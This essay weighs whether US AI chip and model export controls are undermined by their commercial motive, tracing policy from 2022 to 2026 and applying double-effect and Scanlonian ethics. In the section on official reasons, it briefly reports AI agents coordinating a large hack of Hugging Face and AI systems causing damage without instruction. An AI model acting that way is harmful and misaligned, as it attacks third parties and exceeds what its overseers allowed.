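# Does a state's strategic self-interest undermine its safety case for restricting rivals' AI?

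## Unilateral AI controls and the reasons states give for them

A unilateral AI control is a restriction that one state places on other countries' access to AI chips, chipmaking tools, models or services, without their agreement. The United States has many such controls, mostly aimed at China. American officials defend them as protection against weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and repression. They also say, often in the same document, that the controls keep American industry ahead of its rivals. Whether this competitive purpose undermines the safety case depends partly on the particular governments involved and partly on an old ethical question about whether a government's reasons for adopting a policy matter if the policy is right.

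### What a state can withhold

The controls began with chips, the specialised processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. Chipmaking tools came next, because a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them, and very few companies build the machines it would need. A third target is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. The last is remote access. A customer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, or send queries to a model that runs there, without any hardware crossing a border. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes American policy as following roughly this path. Its account ends in 2026, when the Trump administration restricted foreign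 access to the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic.

Few governments could impose such controls. According to the same analysis, American firms accounted for 96 percent of the computing capacity from major companies' AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent. Three American companies, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands dominate chipmaking tools. The United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 percent of the value in that market. Washington therefore needs very little help to cut off chips and somewhat more to cut off tools, and it has worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments on tools since 2022. Controls that allies join are still unilateral in the sense used here, because the target country never agreed to them.

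A company that wants to ship a listed item must apply for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department. For some destinations the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", which means that it will normally refuse. American law also covers goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, so a Commerce Department rule can bind a factory in a third country whose government had no part in writing the rule.

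How well the controls work is a separate dispute, but it affects the safety case for them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer the "chokepoint" they once were, because developers now gain a great deal from better algorithms and because smuggling is widespread. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model despite limits on its hardware. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The American Action Forum concludes that controls can slow a rival but not stop it. If a ban does not reduce a danger, the safety case for it fails whatever the state's motives. The case is harder to judge when a ban reduces the danger and also benefits the state that imposes it.

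### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

In a speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, President Biden's national security adviser said the United States had previously taken a "sliding scale" approach, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the technology restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year showed that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The speech mentions neither runaway AI nor terrorists using chatbots. This omission is weak evidence about what the administration feared, because the occasion was a summit on technological competition, but it shows that the administration could argue for a maximal lead without appealing to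 the risk of AI catastrophe.

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau issued the first of the broad chip rules, which it set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips or parts for its supercomputers. They also needed one to supply any Chinese factory that made chips beyond certain thresholds, such as logic chips with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The Bureau would apply the presumption of denial to applications to supply Chinese-owned factories, and judge those for multinationals' factories case by case. American citizens and companies could no longer support production at these factories without permission. The Bureau added more chip controls in October 2023.

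The Biden administration's last major step was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, issued on 13 January 2025. It reached far beyond China, sorting all countries into tiers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners could buy advanced GPUs without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, stayed under the presumption of denial. The rule capped most other countries at the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs for buyers without special status, but a government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence, and companies that met American security standards could buy much more.

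The rule also covered model weights, and the law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, describes this as the first export control on model weights in American regulation. According to the Bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt. Another provision shows how hard it can be to separate the purposes. American companies with the widest permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States, which makes theft and diversion harder and also keeps a large industry at home.

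The caps never took effect. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau's notice, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gives two reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation and demoted dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". The controls on China stayed in place, and on the same day the Bureau warned companies about using certain Huawei chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. The administration has since tightened some controls and loosened others, for example by allowing sales of one advanced Nvidia chip in return for a payment to the government.

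Congress has meanwhile moved towards stricter law. The American Action Forum describes four bills with support in both parties:

- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version under which exported chips must, within a year of enactment, carry or come under some mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them.
- The MATCH Act would close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to adopt similar ones.
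- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to chips that foreigners use through the cloud.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into statute.

By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach three export control measures to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) suggested that a scandal involving Nvidia would make the measures more likely to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.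 The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills were not yet law in early December.

### Four kinds of official reason

Officials tend to put all their reasons under the heading of national security. It helps to take them apart.

The first kind of reason is to prevent catastrophe. Its fullest official statement is the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Citing American intelligence assessments, the Bureau warned that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and support powerful cyberattacks. The fear is that someone with modest skills could use a capable model to start an epidemic or disable systems on which millions of people depend, or that AI systems could do such damage without being instructed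 to. Events of 2026 have made this less speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes how Anthropic held back a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human, Stanford researchers used AI to help engineer viruses that kill bacteria, and hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a large hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

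Military advantage is a different reason for controls. In October 2022 the Bureau objected that China was using advanced chips to build "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction" and to speed up its military decisions. Its concern was that a rival army was getting stronger. A better Chinese missile threatens only some countries, whereas a biological weapon in the hands of an amateur threatens China as well as the United States, so Beijing has its own reasons to want it prevented. This change is easy to miss because the statements of both years use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Anyone who reads the 2022 rules as an early measure against AI catastrophe is attributing a later argument to them.

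The third kind of reason is human rights. The Bureau accused China in 2022 of using its computing power to monitor its own citizens, and the statements of January 2025 mention mass surveillance again. This reason is also public-spirited, but it has little to do with catastrophe. A control that failed to prevent any disaster might still be worth having for the sake of human rights.

Officials have also openly cited the commercial and technological lead. The White House wrote in January 2025 that it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". A senior official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts" (Defense One, 2025). The Trump administration dropped most of the softer language. Its notice withdrawing the diffusion rule closes with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance" and mentions neither biological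 weapons nor surveillance. The web page for its *AI Action Plan* describes a race in which the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and "reap broad economic and security benefits".

American law ties these reasons together. The Bureau acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the diffusion rule quotes that statute's declaration that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing. Under the statute, an official who protects that lead is protecting security. Finding a commercial purpose in these controls therefore reveals nothing hidden, and a critic would need to show that the safety reason had little or no influence on them. Official statements cannot settle that, since governments write them to persuade. The boasts about dominance are no more trustworthy than the talk of protecting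 humanity, even though admissions usually deserve more trust, because a promise of American dominance is popular at home and officials risk nothing by making it.

### One ban and several words for it

In a hypothetical case, country A makes the best chips and country B buys them. A's government learns that laboratories in B are close to building a model that would help a small group make a pandemic virus, so it bans chip sales to B. The ban reduces the danger, but it also makes B's AI companies fall behind. Their customers switch to A's companies, and A grows richer.

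A's intention is what it aims at, as an end or as a means. It aims for B to have fewer chips as a means and, if its announcement is honest, for a lower risk of a pandemic as the end. Its motive is the further reason or desire that explains why it has that aim. Two officials in A can sign the same ban from different motives, one because they dread an epidemic and the other because a cousin's company will pick up B's customers. An official moved by both public-spirited and self-interested reasons has mixed motives, which is surely common in governments. The distinction between intention and motive is not perfectly sharp, because someone who bans chips in order to win customers also has winning them as an aim.

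A's officials may have foreseen the extra wealth without acting for its sake, which would make it a side effect. The fact that A gained therefore does not prove that gain was its motive. A health ministry, a trade ministry and a few hundred legislators may also have supported the ban for different reasons, so a state's "motive" is shorthand for some rough sum of theirs.

Now suppose that the officials cared only about the customers and cited the danger of a pandemic because it sounded better. Their stated reason is then a pretext, meaning that it is not the reason they acted, or not the main one. Someone who gives a pretext misreports why they acted, but everything they say about the world can still be true. In this case, the laboratories in B really were close, and the ban really did lower the risk.

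The ban can be judged by its permissibility and its legitimacy. Permissibility is whether an act may be done, regardless of whether the agent deserves praise or blame for it. The official with the cousin deserves no praise, but signing the ban may still have been permissible. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a rule, regardless of whether people accept it. A's government presumably has the right to regulate its own exporters. It is much less clear whether it may also forbid a company in country C to sell to B on the ground that the company used A's technology, and this stays unclear even if the company complies without complaint.

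### Three questions about the same ban

Arguments about chip controls often run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Whether the ban is permissible depends on how serious the danger is, how much the ban reduces it, how much the ban harms people in B who have nothing to do with the dangerous laboratories, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether it also depends on the motives of A's officials.

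A ban could be good for everyone and still be illegitimate if A had no right to make that decision for others. The diffusion rule raised this problem sharply because it capped the computing power that countries with no say in US policy could buy from American suppliers, and offered to raise the cap for governments that aligned their policies with Washington's. A could also act within its rights over its own exports and still do wrong, for instance by cutting off chips that B's hospitals need.

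Whether others should believe the reasons A gives is a question about evidence, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Every country may have good reason to welcome a ban even if the government imposing it is lying about its motives, and nobody may believe a government that is telling the truth if it obviously stands to profit. Belief matters even to someone who thinks motives are morally irrelevant. If B concludes that A's talk of pandemics is cover for a trade war, B has less reason to share what it knows about its own laboratories, and A may need that information to limit the danger.

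There are four views on how A's self-interest affects its case. The first is that a bad motive can make a policy wrong even when there are good reasons for it. The second is that only the rule's justification counts, and the motives of the people who made it reflect on them rather than on the rule. The third is that A may pursue advantage as long as it would not have imposed the ban without the safety purpose. The fourth is that keeping the lead is itself the safety measure, so there are not two purposes to weigh.

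## The view that a bad motive can make a justified policy wrong

Intentionalism is the view that an agent's intentions can by themselves make an otherwise acceptable act impermissible or an otherwise acceptable policy illegitimate. An intentionalist can agree that the laboratories in country B were dangerous and that country A's chip ban made everyone safer, and still think A did wrong because its officials intended to ruin B's companies. A motive such as greed matters here because it shapes what people intend, so officials who want A's companies to make money may come to aim at losses for B's.

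McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that most philosophers accepted some version of this view until about 1970. By 2009 it was probably a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, McMahan read submissions from junior philosophers who dismissed the view's best-known form in a footnote. He thinks they dismissed it too quickly, and he begins his defence of it with the case of war.

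### Double effect and the two bombers

The best-known intentionalist principle is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It concerns acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan, on which a person may do such an act if it meets four conditions:

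- The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

In Catholic teaching, the ban on intending an innocent person's death is absolute. Secular defenders often hold the weaker view that causing a harm as a means needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. The weaker version is the right one for export controls, since hardly anyone thinks a state may never set a foreign company back on purpose. Under both versions, harm caused as a side effect must still be in proportion to the good, and the political theorist Michael Walzer adds that those who cause it must accept some extra risk or sacrifice to reduce it.

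In McMahan's version of the standard illustration, two pilots on the just side of a war each bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroy both buildings, and thereby win the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. He foresees that the children will die, but their deaths contribute nothing to his plan. The terror bomber attacks the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the deaths to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. Most people think that the tactical bomber may drop his bombs if the military gain is large enough, and that the terror bomber may not. Since the pilots' movements and the results, including the number of children killed, are the same in both cases, the obvious explanation is that the pilots intend different things.

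Anyone who rejects that explanation needs another account of the bombers. Jonathan Bennett, an early critic of double effect, accepted that terror bombing may be all right under the same restrictions as tactical bombing. One could also condemn both pilots, but nearly every modern war kills bystanders, so this amounts to pacifism in practice. A third response is to look for some other difference between them. T. M. Scanlon proposes that only the tactical bomber gains a military advantage. McMahan replies by imagining a pilot whose enemy holds regular referendums and surrenders automatically if support for the war falls below a threshold. The pilot kills enough of the war's civilian supporters to bring support below that threshold. McMahan argues that military advantage is only a neutral step on the way to winning. If killing innocent people can be justified when it leads to victory through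 that step, it is hard to see why it should be wrong when the deaths end the war directly. Yet most people would condemn this pilot, and double effect explains why without any additions.

McMahan's case rests on the claim that one fairly simple principle accounts for many firm moral beliefs, whereas the proposed replacements look like a collection of special exceptions. He concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to include intentions. So his argument is only as strong as the beliefs about cases it tries to preserve. But even some opponents of the view that intentions matter think the standard objections to it are poor. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, argues that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility but finds flaws in the most prominent arguments for that conclusion, and relies instead on the failure of arguments that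 intentions are relevant.

### What the victims can complain of

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offers a reason why the children in the hospital should care which pilot bombs them. Someone who harms people by making them part of a plan offensively presumes that they are available for that person's purposes. Quinn concludes that people's rights protect them more strongly against such treatment than against harm that is only a by-product. The children have a right not to be bombed by either pilot, but the terror bomber needs a better reason to override it. On this account, the intention makes the infringement of an existing right worse, but nobody has a separate right that others act from good motives.

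Frances Kamm denies that the children have any such complaint. In a passage McMahan quotes, she argues that the victims cannot cite anything that affects them as a reason for the terror bomber not to act, because they would have died in the same way at the same moment if the tactical bomber had flown the mission. By the same reasoning, B's companies could not object to A's greed, because they would have lost the same customers if A had imposed the ban from an honest motive.

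McMahan answers with a case called the Altruistic Killer, which he builds up in stages. An innocent man's enemy is about to murder him. You could stop her by shooting her first, but the only gun available has a recoil that would break several of your bones. You are permitted to let the man die rather than suffer those injuries.

Now suppose you are unusually selfless and would normally accept the broken bones. This time you don't save the man, because his organs could save several other people. If intentions are irrelevant, this must be permissible too, since you were already allowed not to save him and only your reason has changed.

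Then you realise that the enemy may damage the organs. You shoot the man in the head yourself to keep them usable, and break your bones after all.

The man dies no earlier than he would have done anyway, so no effect on him gives you a reason not to shoot. Yet it seems clear that you may not shoot him. Kamm accepts that killing is often harder to justify than letting someone die. If that explains why the shooting is wrong, then a fact about the agent can make an act wrong even when the act leaves the victim no worse off. Kamm objected to intentionalism because it relied on this kind of fact. McMahan concludes that if the right not to be killed can be stronger than the right to be saved, the right not to be killed as a means may also be stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect.

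This is a good reply to Kamm, but it doesn't prove Quinn's claim. Shooting a man differs from standing by in what you do to him, whereas both bombers do the same thing to the children. A critic can therefore accept the moral difference between killing and letting die but reject the one between the two bombers. It also sometimes seems permissible to kill a person who would have died anyway, as in Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who can save nineteen villagers from execution only by shooting the twentieth. McMahan admits that he leaves open the large question of when this is allowed.

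### Emergencies and insults

Opponents of intentionalism have their own cases, in which someone seems to act permissibly with a bad intention. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a man who gives his dying wife what he believes is poison but is actually the only cure. Scanlon imagines a woman who hates a man but saves his life to stop his heir, her political opponent, from spending the inheritance on a campaign. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that confounding factors undermine the cases that Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon offer, and that intentions can affect permissibility once those factors are removed. One such factor in these two cases is that someone dies if the badly motivated person does nothing. Readers therefore strongly want the act to happen, and may call it permissible for that reason alone.

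As a test of whether motives matter, the hypothetical chip ban has the same defect, because a pandemic may follow if A does nothing. A fairer test would be a ban whose safety benefit barely justifies its harm, imposed by officials who wanted that harm. In that case, it is much less obvious that their intentions are irrelevant.

Hallvard Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) imagines that you recently entered a talent competition, and that the judges turned away in disgust and threw you out in the preliminary round. Someone tells your friends this in front of you, purely to humiliate you. The story is true and would have come out eventually. Lillehammer argues that the intention cannot be separated from the act here, because the intention to humiliate is part of what makes the act a humiliation. Once people see that it was one, they normally need no deeper explanation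 of why it was wrong. You might be so used to this person's bullying that the remark doesn't hurt, and still think it was wrong.

States also humiliate each other, and a ban that A imposed only to humiliate B would be open to the same objection. But a chip ban is not inherently an insult. The same order could be meant to prevent a pandemic or to win a trade war, so the humiliation case supports a critic only after the critic has shown which purpose the ban had.

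### The argument against a self-interested control

Intentionalists mostly write about bombs and poison, so a critic of AI controls has to extend their reasoning to trade. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. A's officials aimed at losses for B's companies, because A's companies would gain from them.
2. A loss that someone aims at for the sake of the benefit is harder to justify than an equal loss that is a side effect of preventing a disaster.
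3. Aiming at these losses was wrongful, so the officials acted impermissibly in imposing the ban.
4. If the officials acted impermissibly in imposing the ban, the ban itself is wrong.

Whether the officials aimed at the losses is partly a question of evidence, but a hypothetical case roughly illustrates what aiming at them would mean. Suppose that B's harmless companies found other chips and kept all their customers, while the dangerous laboratories stayed blocked. Officials who cared only about safety would be relieved, while officials who wanted the companies to lose customers would look for a way to cut off the new supply. Critics should not be quick to conclude that a government had the second motive. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove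 of it. Someone who already dislikes American controls will therefore tend to see Chinese losses as deliberate.

There is also a conceptual difficulty, since an official might protest that A wanted only more customers for its own firms and that B's losses were an unfortunate side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses the same argument in war. Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders, so he could claim not to intend their deaths. Quinn blocks this argument by widening the doctrine to require a stronger justification whenever an agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose and they come to harm through it, even if the harm itself is not part of the plan.

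Quinn's version answers the official's excuse, but it also applies to an honest ban. A government that cares only about preventing the pandemic still deliberately keeps chips from the dangerous laboratories. If harmless companies might resell their chips, it deliberately denies them chips too, because that is how the ban works. The argument depends on distinguishing a loss that A uses as a means from one that is only a side effect, and Quinn's version removes much of that distinction.

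The claim that an intended loss is harder to justify is also more plausible for deaths than for lost sales. Double effect is a principle about grave harms, and its defenders do not think that every intended grave harm is wrong. A surgeon, for example, may amputate a leg to save a life. Lillehammer suggests that the more important distinction may be between harm as a means and harm as an end. His example is a colleague who spreads slander out of sheer malice, with no business objective. A government would be like that colleague if it wanted B's companies to fail because it hated B, but not if it wanted the market. The commercial language in the American statements is about the market.

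### Is it wrong to want a competitor to lose?

A baker who opens a shop across the road from another baker hopes to take the other's customers, and nobody thinks this is impermissible. Quinn saw that his principle had to allow such competition. McMahan explains that it does so by counting an intention against an act only if the act would infringe a right even without the intention. The established baker has no right to keep the customers, so the newcomer's intention doesn't count against opening the shop. B's companies likewise have no general right that A's companies sell them chips. They may have narrower claims, for instance under a signed contract or a trade agreement in which A promised not to restrict exports. Where they have no such claim, they have no complaint about A's motives under Quinn's version of double effect.

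McMahan thinks Quinn's restriction goes too far. In one of his counterexamples, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike the uncle and bring the inheritance sooner. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does strike him. The request violates no right, yet the nephew's hope seems to change its morality. If so, an intention can matter even where no right exists beforehand, and B's companies might have a grievance after all. But the nephew was hoping for a death. If he had hoped only that his uncle would miss a telephone bid on a painting they both wanted, the request would have been sly, but few people would call it impermissible.

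A later paper by McMahan, one of intentionalism's leading defenders, further weakens the critic's case. Replying to Scanlon's story of the rescuer, McMahan says that intentionalists claim only that people must not act for wrongful reasons, not that they must act for the best one. Depriving an opponent of campaign money is not wrongful as long as the means are not, so the rescuer may save a life in order to hurt her opponent's campaign. Her case closely resembles that of a government that prevents a pandemic in order to hurt a competitor. On McMahan's account, then, a commercial motive does not make an otherwise justified ban impermissible.

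The critic's best answer is that a ban is not an acceptable means of competing. The baker attracts customers with bread, while A uses the law, and its rules may bind companies in third countries as well as its own. This is a real difference, but it makes the objection about A's means rather than its motive. Suppose the baker reports the rival's kitchen to the health inspector, who closes it. The closure is right if the kitchen is full of rats and wrong if it is clean, whether the baker is delighted by it or sincerely worried about hygiene.

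Intentionalism has more force when the intended loss is grave and falls on people who have no part in the danger. If B's hospitals depended on A's chips, and A wanted patients to suffer so that B's government would give way in some other dispute, A would be doing something much closer to terror bombing. Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech presented export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries, and an intentionalist would want to know who was meant to bear them. Misery for civilians is a graver moral injury than a setback for an army's weapons programme, and lost market share is much less serious than either.

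### The policy and the people behind it

Even if the critic answers these objections and shows that A's officials acted impermissibly, it would not follow that the ban should be lifted. McMahan describes a military commander who has good reason to destroy an enemy facility despite the hospital beside it, and who can send one of two pilots. The first has the right intentions but would probably miss, if he were not shot down first. The second is an excellent pilot but would fly the mission in order to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him, because the mission is justified and the pilot is responsible for his own intentions. Similarly, a legislature could rightly order a chip ban and leave it to an official who signs it for the sake of a cousin's profits.

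The same reasoning applies to outsiders. *Permissibly encouraging the impermissible* (2004) rejects the assumption that encouraging a wrong act is always wrong, and it discusses acts that are wrong only because of the intention behind them. If that is right, an ally that fears a pandemic may permissibly help A enforce its ban, even while believing that A's motive is money. A later government in A may also keep the ban unchanged for better reasons.

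Some defenders of double effect go further in separating the act from the person. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics are wrong to think the doctrine makes permissibility depend on a particular agent's character. Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, takes this to mean that permissibility depends on the intention with which someone could perform the act. On that reading, a ban that a government could impose for the sake of safety would pass the doctrine's test of intention, whoever imposed it and for whatever reason. Enoch himself doubts that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm has any moral weight of its own when states act.

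McMahan would not clear the officials of wrongdoing. But he says that if bombing the facility is justified, the terror bomber should have bombed it with the aim of destroying it. Similarly, A's officials should keep the ban but stop aiming at B's losses. If they changed only their aim, B's companies would be just as short of chips as before.

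## The view that only the justification of the rule counts

If A's officials could put things right by changing their aim without changing the ban, perhaps nothing was wrong with the ban itself. Anti-intentionalists think nothing was. They hold that intentions affect permissibility or legitimacy only indirectly, such as through the consequences they make likely. If the danger in B was real and the ban was a fair way to reduce it, A could permissibly impose it, even if its officials did so for the money. The officials may still be greedy, and voters may have good reason to remove them.

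Philosophers have mostly developed this view as one about individuals. Someone could accept it for governments but reject it for individuals, and it is probably easier to defend for governments.

### The pilot's question

Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. A believer in double effect would have to answer that it depends on whether he is aiming at the factory or at the children. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Thomson calls this a "queer performance" and asks whether anyone can really think that the pilot should decide by looking inward for his intention. The facts that bear on his decision are external, such as how much the factory matters to the war and how many children are in the hospital.

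Similarly, a minister in A might ask a legal adviser whether the chip ban is permissible. A good adviser would ask about the laboratories in B. It would be strange for the adviser to say that the ban is permissible if the minister is worried about a pandemic but forbidden if the minister hopes to help a cousin's company.

McMahan answers that most people throughout history have not found such advice strange. They have assumed that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but not that anyone should decide what is permissible by introspection. A conscientious pilot couldn't do that anyway, because he usually has no intention to examine until he has decided whether he may bomb. The terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs. He may be asking whether he may drop them for that reason, and the answer is no. Thomson herself agrees that terrorising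 the enemy does not justify killing children.

Markoč shares Thomson's conclusion but also thinks the oddness of such advice fails to establish it. Still, McMahan's reply does not fully answer the terror bomber. Once he learns that he must not bomb for the sake of terror, he will want to know whether to take off, and if the mission is important enough for McMahan's commander to send him, the helpful answer is about the factory.

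Thomson explains such cases by separating fault from wrongdoing. People can do wrong without being at fault, and they can be badly at fault while acting permissibly, like the husband who means to poison his wife and cures her. McMahan thinks the husband's false belief complicates the case, because an act can be permissible in relation to the facts but impermissible in relation to the agent's beliefs or evidence. That distinction also helps in judging governments. Suppose A's officials had no intelligence about B's laboratories, cited a pandemic because it sounded good, and turned out to be right. The ban was permissible in relation to the facts but impermissible in relation to their evidence. An anti-intentionalist can make this criticism without mentioning greed, because it would also apply to officials who had merely been careless.

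### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) offers the fullest alternative to double effect. Scanlon separates the deliberative question of whether an agent may do something from the critical question of whether the agent decided well, by taking the right considerations into account in the right way. Suppose you break a promise because it is more profitable to do so. You can fairly be criticized for greed, but the act is wrong because you promised. If you had asked a sensible friend beforehand why you shouldn't do it, the friend would have reminded you of the promise.

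In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon applies this reasoning to bombing. Under the relevant principle, armies may use deadly force only for a military objective, and they must take care to spare civilians and keep losses proportionate. Frightening the public is not a military objective, so a terror raid lacks a justification no matter who flies it. McMahan attacks this step with his example of an enemy that surrenders after a referendum. Scanlon adds that a raid that would both destroy a factory and demoralise the enemy is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone.

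By the same reasoning, A would have to justify its ban by the lower risk of a pandemic, and couldn't count its own companies' profits as a benefit. On this view, self-interest makes the case for a ban neither weaker nor stronger.

Scanlon decides which considerations count by asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject, given the burdens each principle would place on some people and its alternatives would place on others. People could reject a principle that let everyone drop promises at will, because promises would then be useless. They could also reject one that required them to keep every promise, however great the burden. The principle of keeping promises therefore includes its exceptions, and they need a justification too.

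Two hospital cases show how this view can replace an appeal to intention. A patient needs a hospital's whole stock of a drug, which could instead save five others with the same disease. The doctors may give it to the five. Now suppose that the five need organ transplants instead, and that the doctors could withhold the drug from the one patient so that he dies in time for them to use his organs. Scanlon has met nobody who thinks they may do this, although the doctors withhold the drug from him in both cases. According to double effect, the difference is simply that only the doctors in the transplant case intend his death. Scanlon's explanation is that the duty to treat a patient has an exception for others who need the same drug, but none for others who would benefit from the patient's death. People could reasonably reject that second exception because it would turn everyone's body into a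 common resource. Withholding the drug to get the organs is wrong because it violates the duty to treat the patient.

Scanlon writes about individuals, but his test extends fairly easily to states. Everyone, including people in B, would have reason to reject a principle that let any country sell any technology to anyone, because it would expose them to the pandemic. Importers would have reason to reject one that let a country cut off its customers whenever this was profitable. It is much harder to reject a principle that lets a state withhold equipment when the danger is grave, the ban would reduce it and no milder measure would be enough. Even B's harmless companies would find it hard to object. Whether a ban meets these conditions doesn't depend on why A's officials signed the order.

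Scanlon has another, weaker argument. He says that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. Someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason therefore does something permissible. McMahan replies with a man who could easily and safely save a stranger, but would gain nothing by it and doesn't care about her. The only reason to save her is her need, which he can't see as a reason. On Scanlon's view he can't choose to save her, so he would seem to do no wrong by letting her die, which is absurd. The argument is even weaker for governments, since a legislature can write a purpose into a statute and a president can replace officials who ignore it.

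### When intentions matter indirectly

As Lillehammer explains, Scanlon thinks intentions can affect permissibility in several indirect ways. An intention helps to predict what an agent will do next, so B may have reason to care about A's motives even if today's ban is fair. It also contributes to what Scanlon calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance for people of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. An act's meaning can change while its permissibility stays the same. For example, a birthday card from a friend means something different from one sent by a salesman, but both are permitted to send it.

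Sometimes the meaning of an action does affect whether an agent may perform it. In "expression" cases, people pretend to be moved by reasons that don't move them, like a man who fakes concern for a wealthy relative's health to get into the will. In "expectation" cases, someone enters a relationship only because of a belief about the other person's reasons, like the relative who is generous to the man because he seems to care. Scanlon traces the wrong in both kinds of case to a more basic requirement not to mislead people or take advantage of their mistakes.

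On Scanlon's account, the ally who believed a pretext has the strongest complaint about it. Suppose A warns of a pandemic to persuade country C, which makes chipmaking tools, to join the ban, and C's toolmakers lose a great deal of business. If A wanted the market all along, it has wronged C, much as a friend would wrong you by listening to your campaign plans while secretly planning to run for the same office. B has no such complaint, because it never relied on A's word.

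B would have a better complaint if A used the chips to extract favours. Scanlon discusses a boss who threatens to dismiss an employee for refusing sex. The threat is wrong even if the boss has good independent reasons to make the employee redundant, and one of Scanlon's explanations is that it gives the boss unjustifiable control over the employee. Similarly, even if A could rightly cut off B's chips, it might have no right to offer them back in return for, say, a vote at the United Nations.

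### The gangster and the fanatics

The political philosopher Matthias Brinkmann applies anti-intentionalism to governments. He describes a political decision as involving a decision-maker, a procedure, the content of the decision, its foreseeable outcomes and an intention. Most theorists agree that the first four bear on legitimacy in some way. Brinkmann's political anti-intentionalism is the claim that rulers' intentions make no fundamental difference to legitimacy.

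Brinkmann begins with a gangster who regards everyone as a tool and would torture or kill Smith, who sells him coffee, for the slightest enjoyment. This time the gangster queues, orders, pays and leaves. Brinkmann thinks the gangster is repellent but acted permissibly. If Smith sensed the menace and was terrified, or if slow service would have sent the gangster into a violent rage, buying the coffee might be wrong, but because of the fear or the risk rather than his attitude to Smith. A well-meaning customer who knew he was prone to a violent twitch in coffee shops should stay out too.

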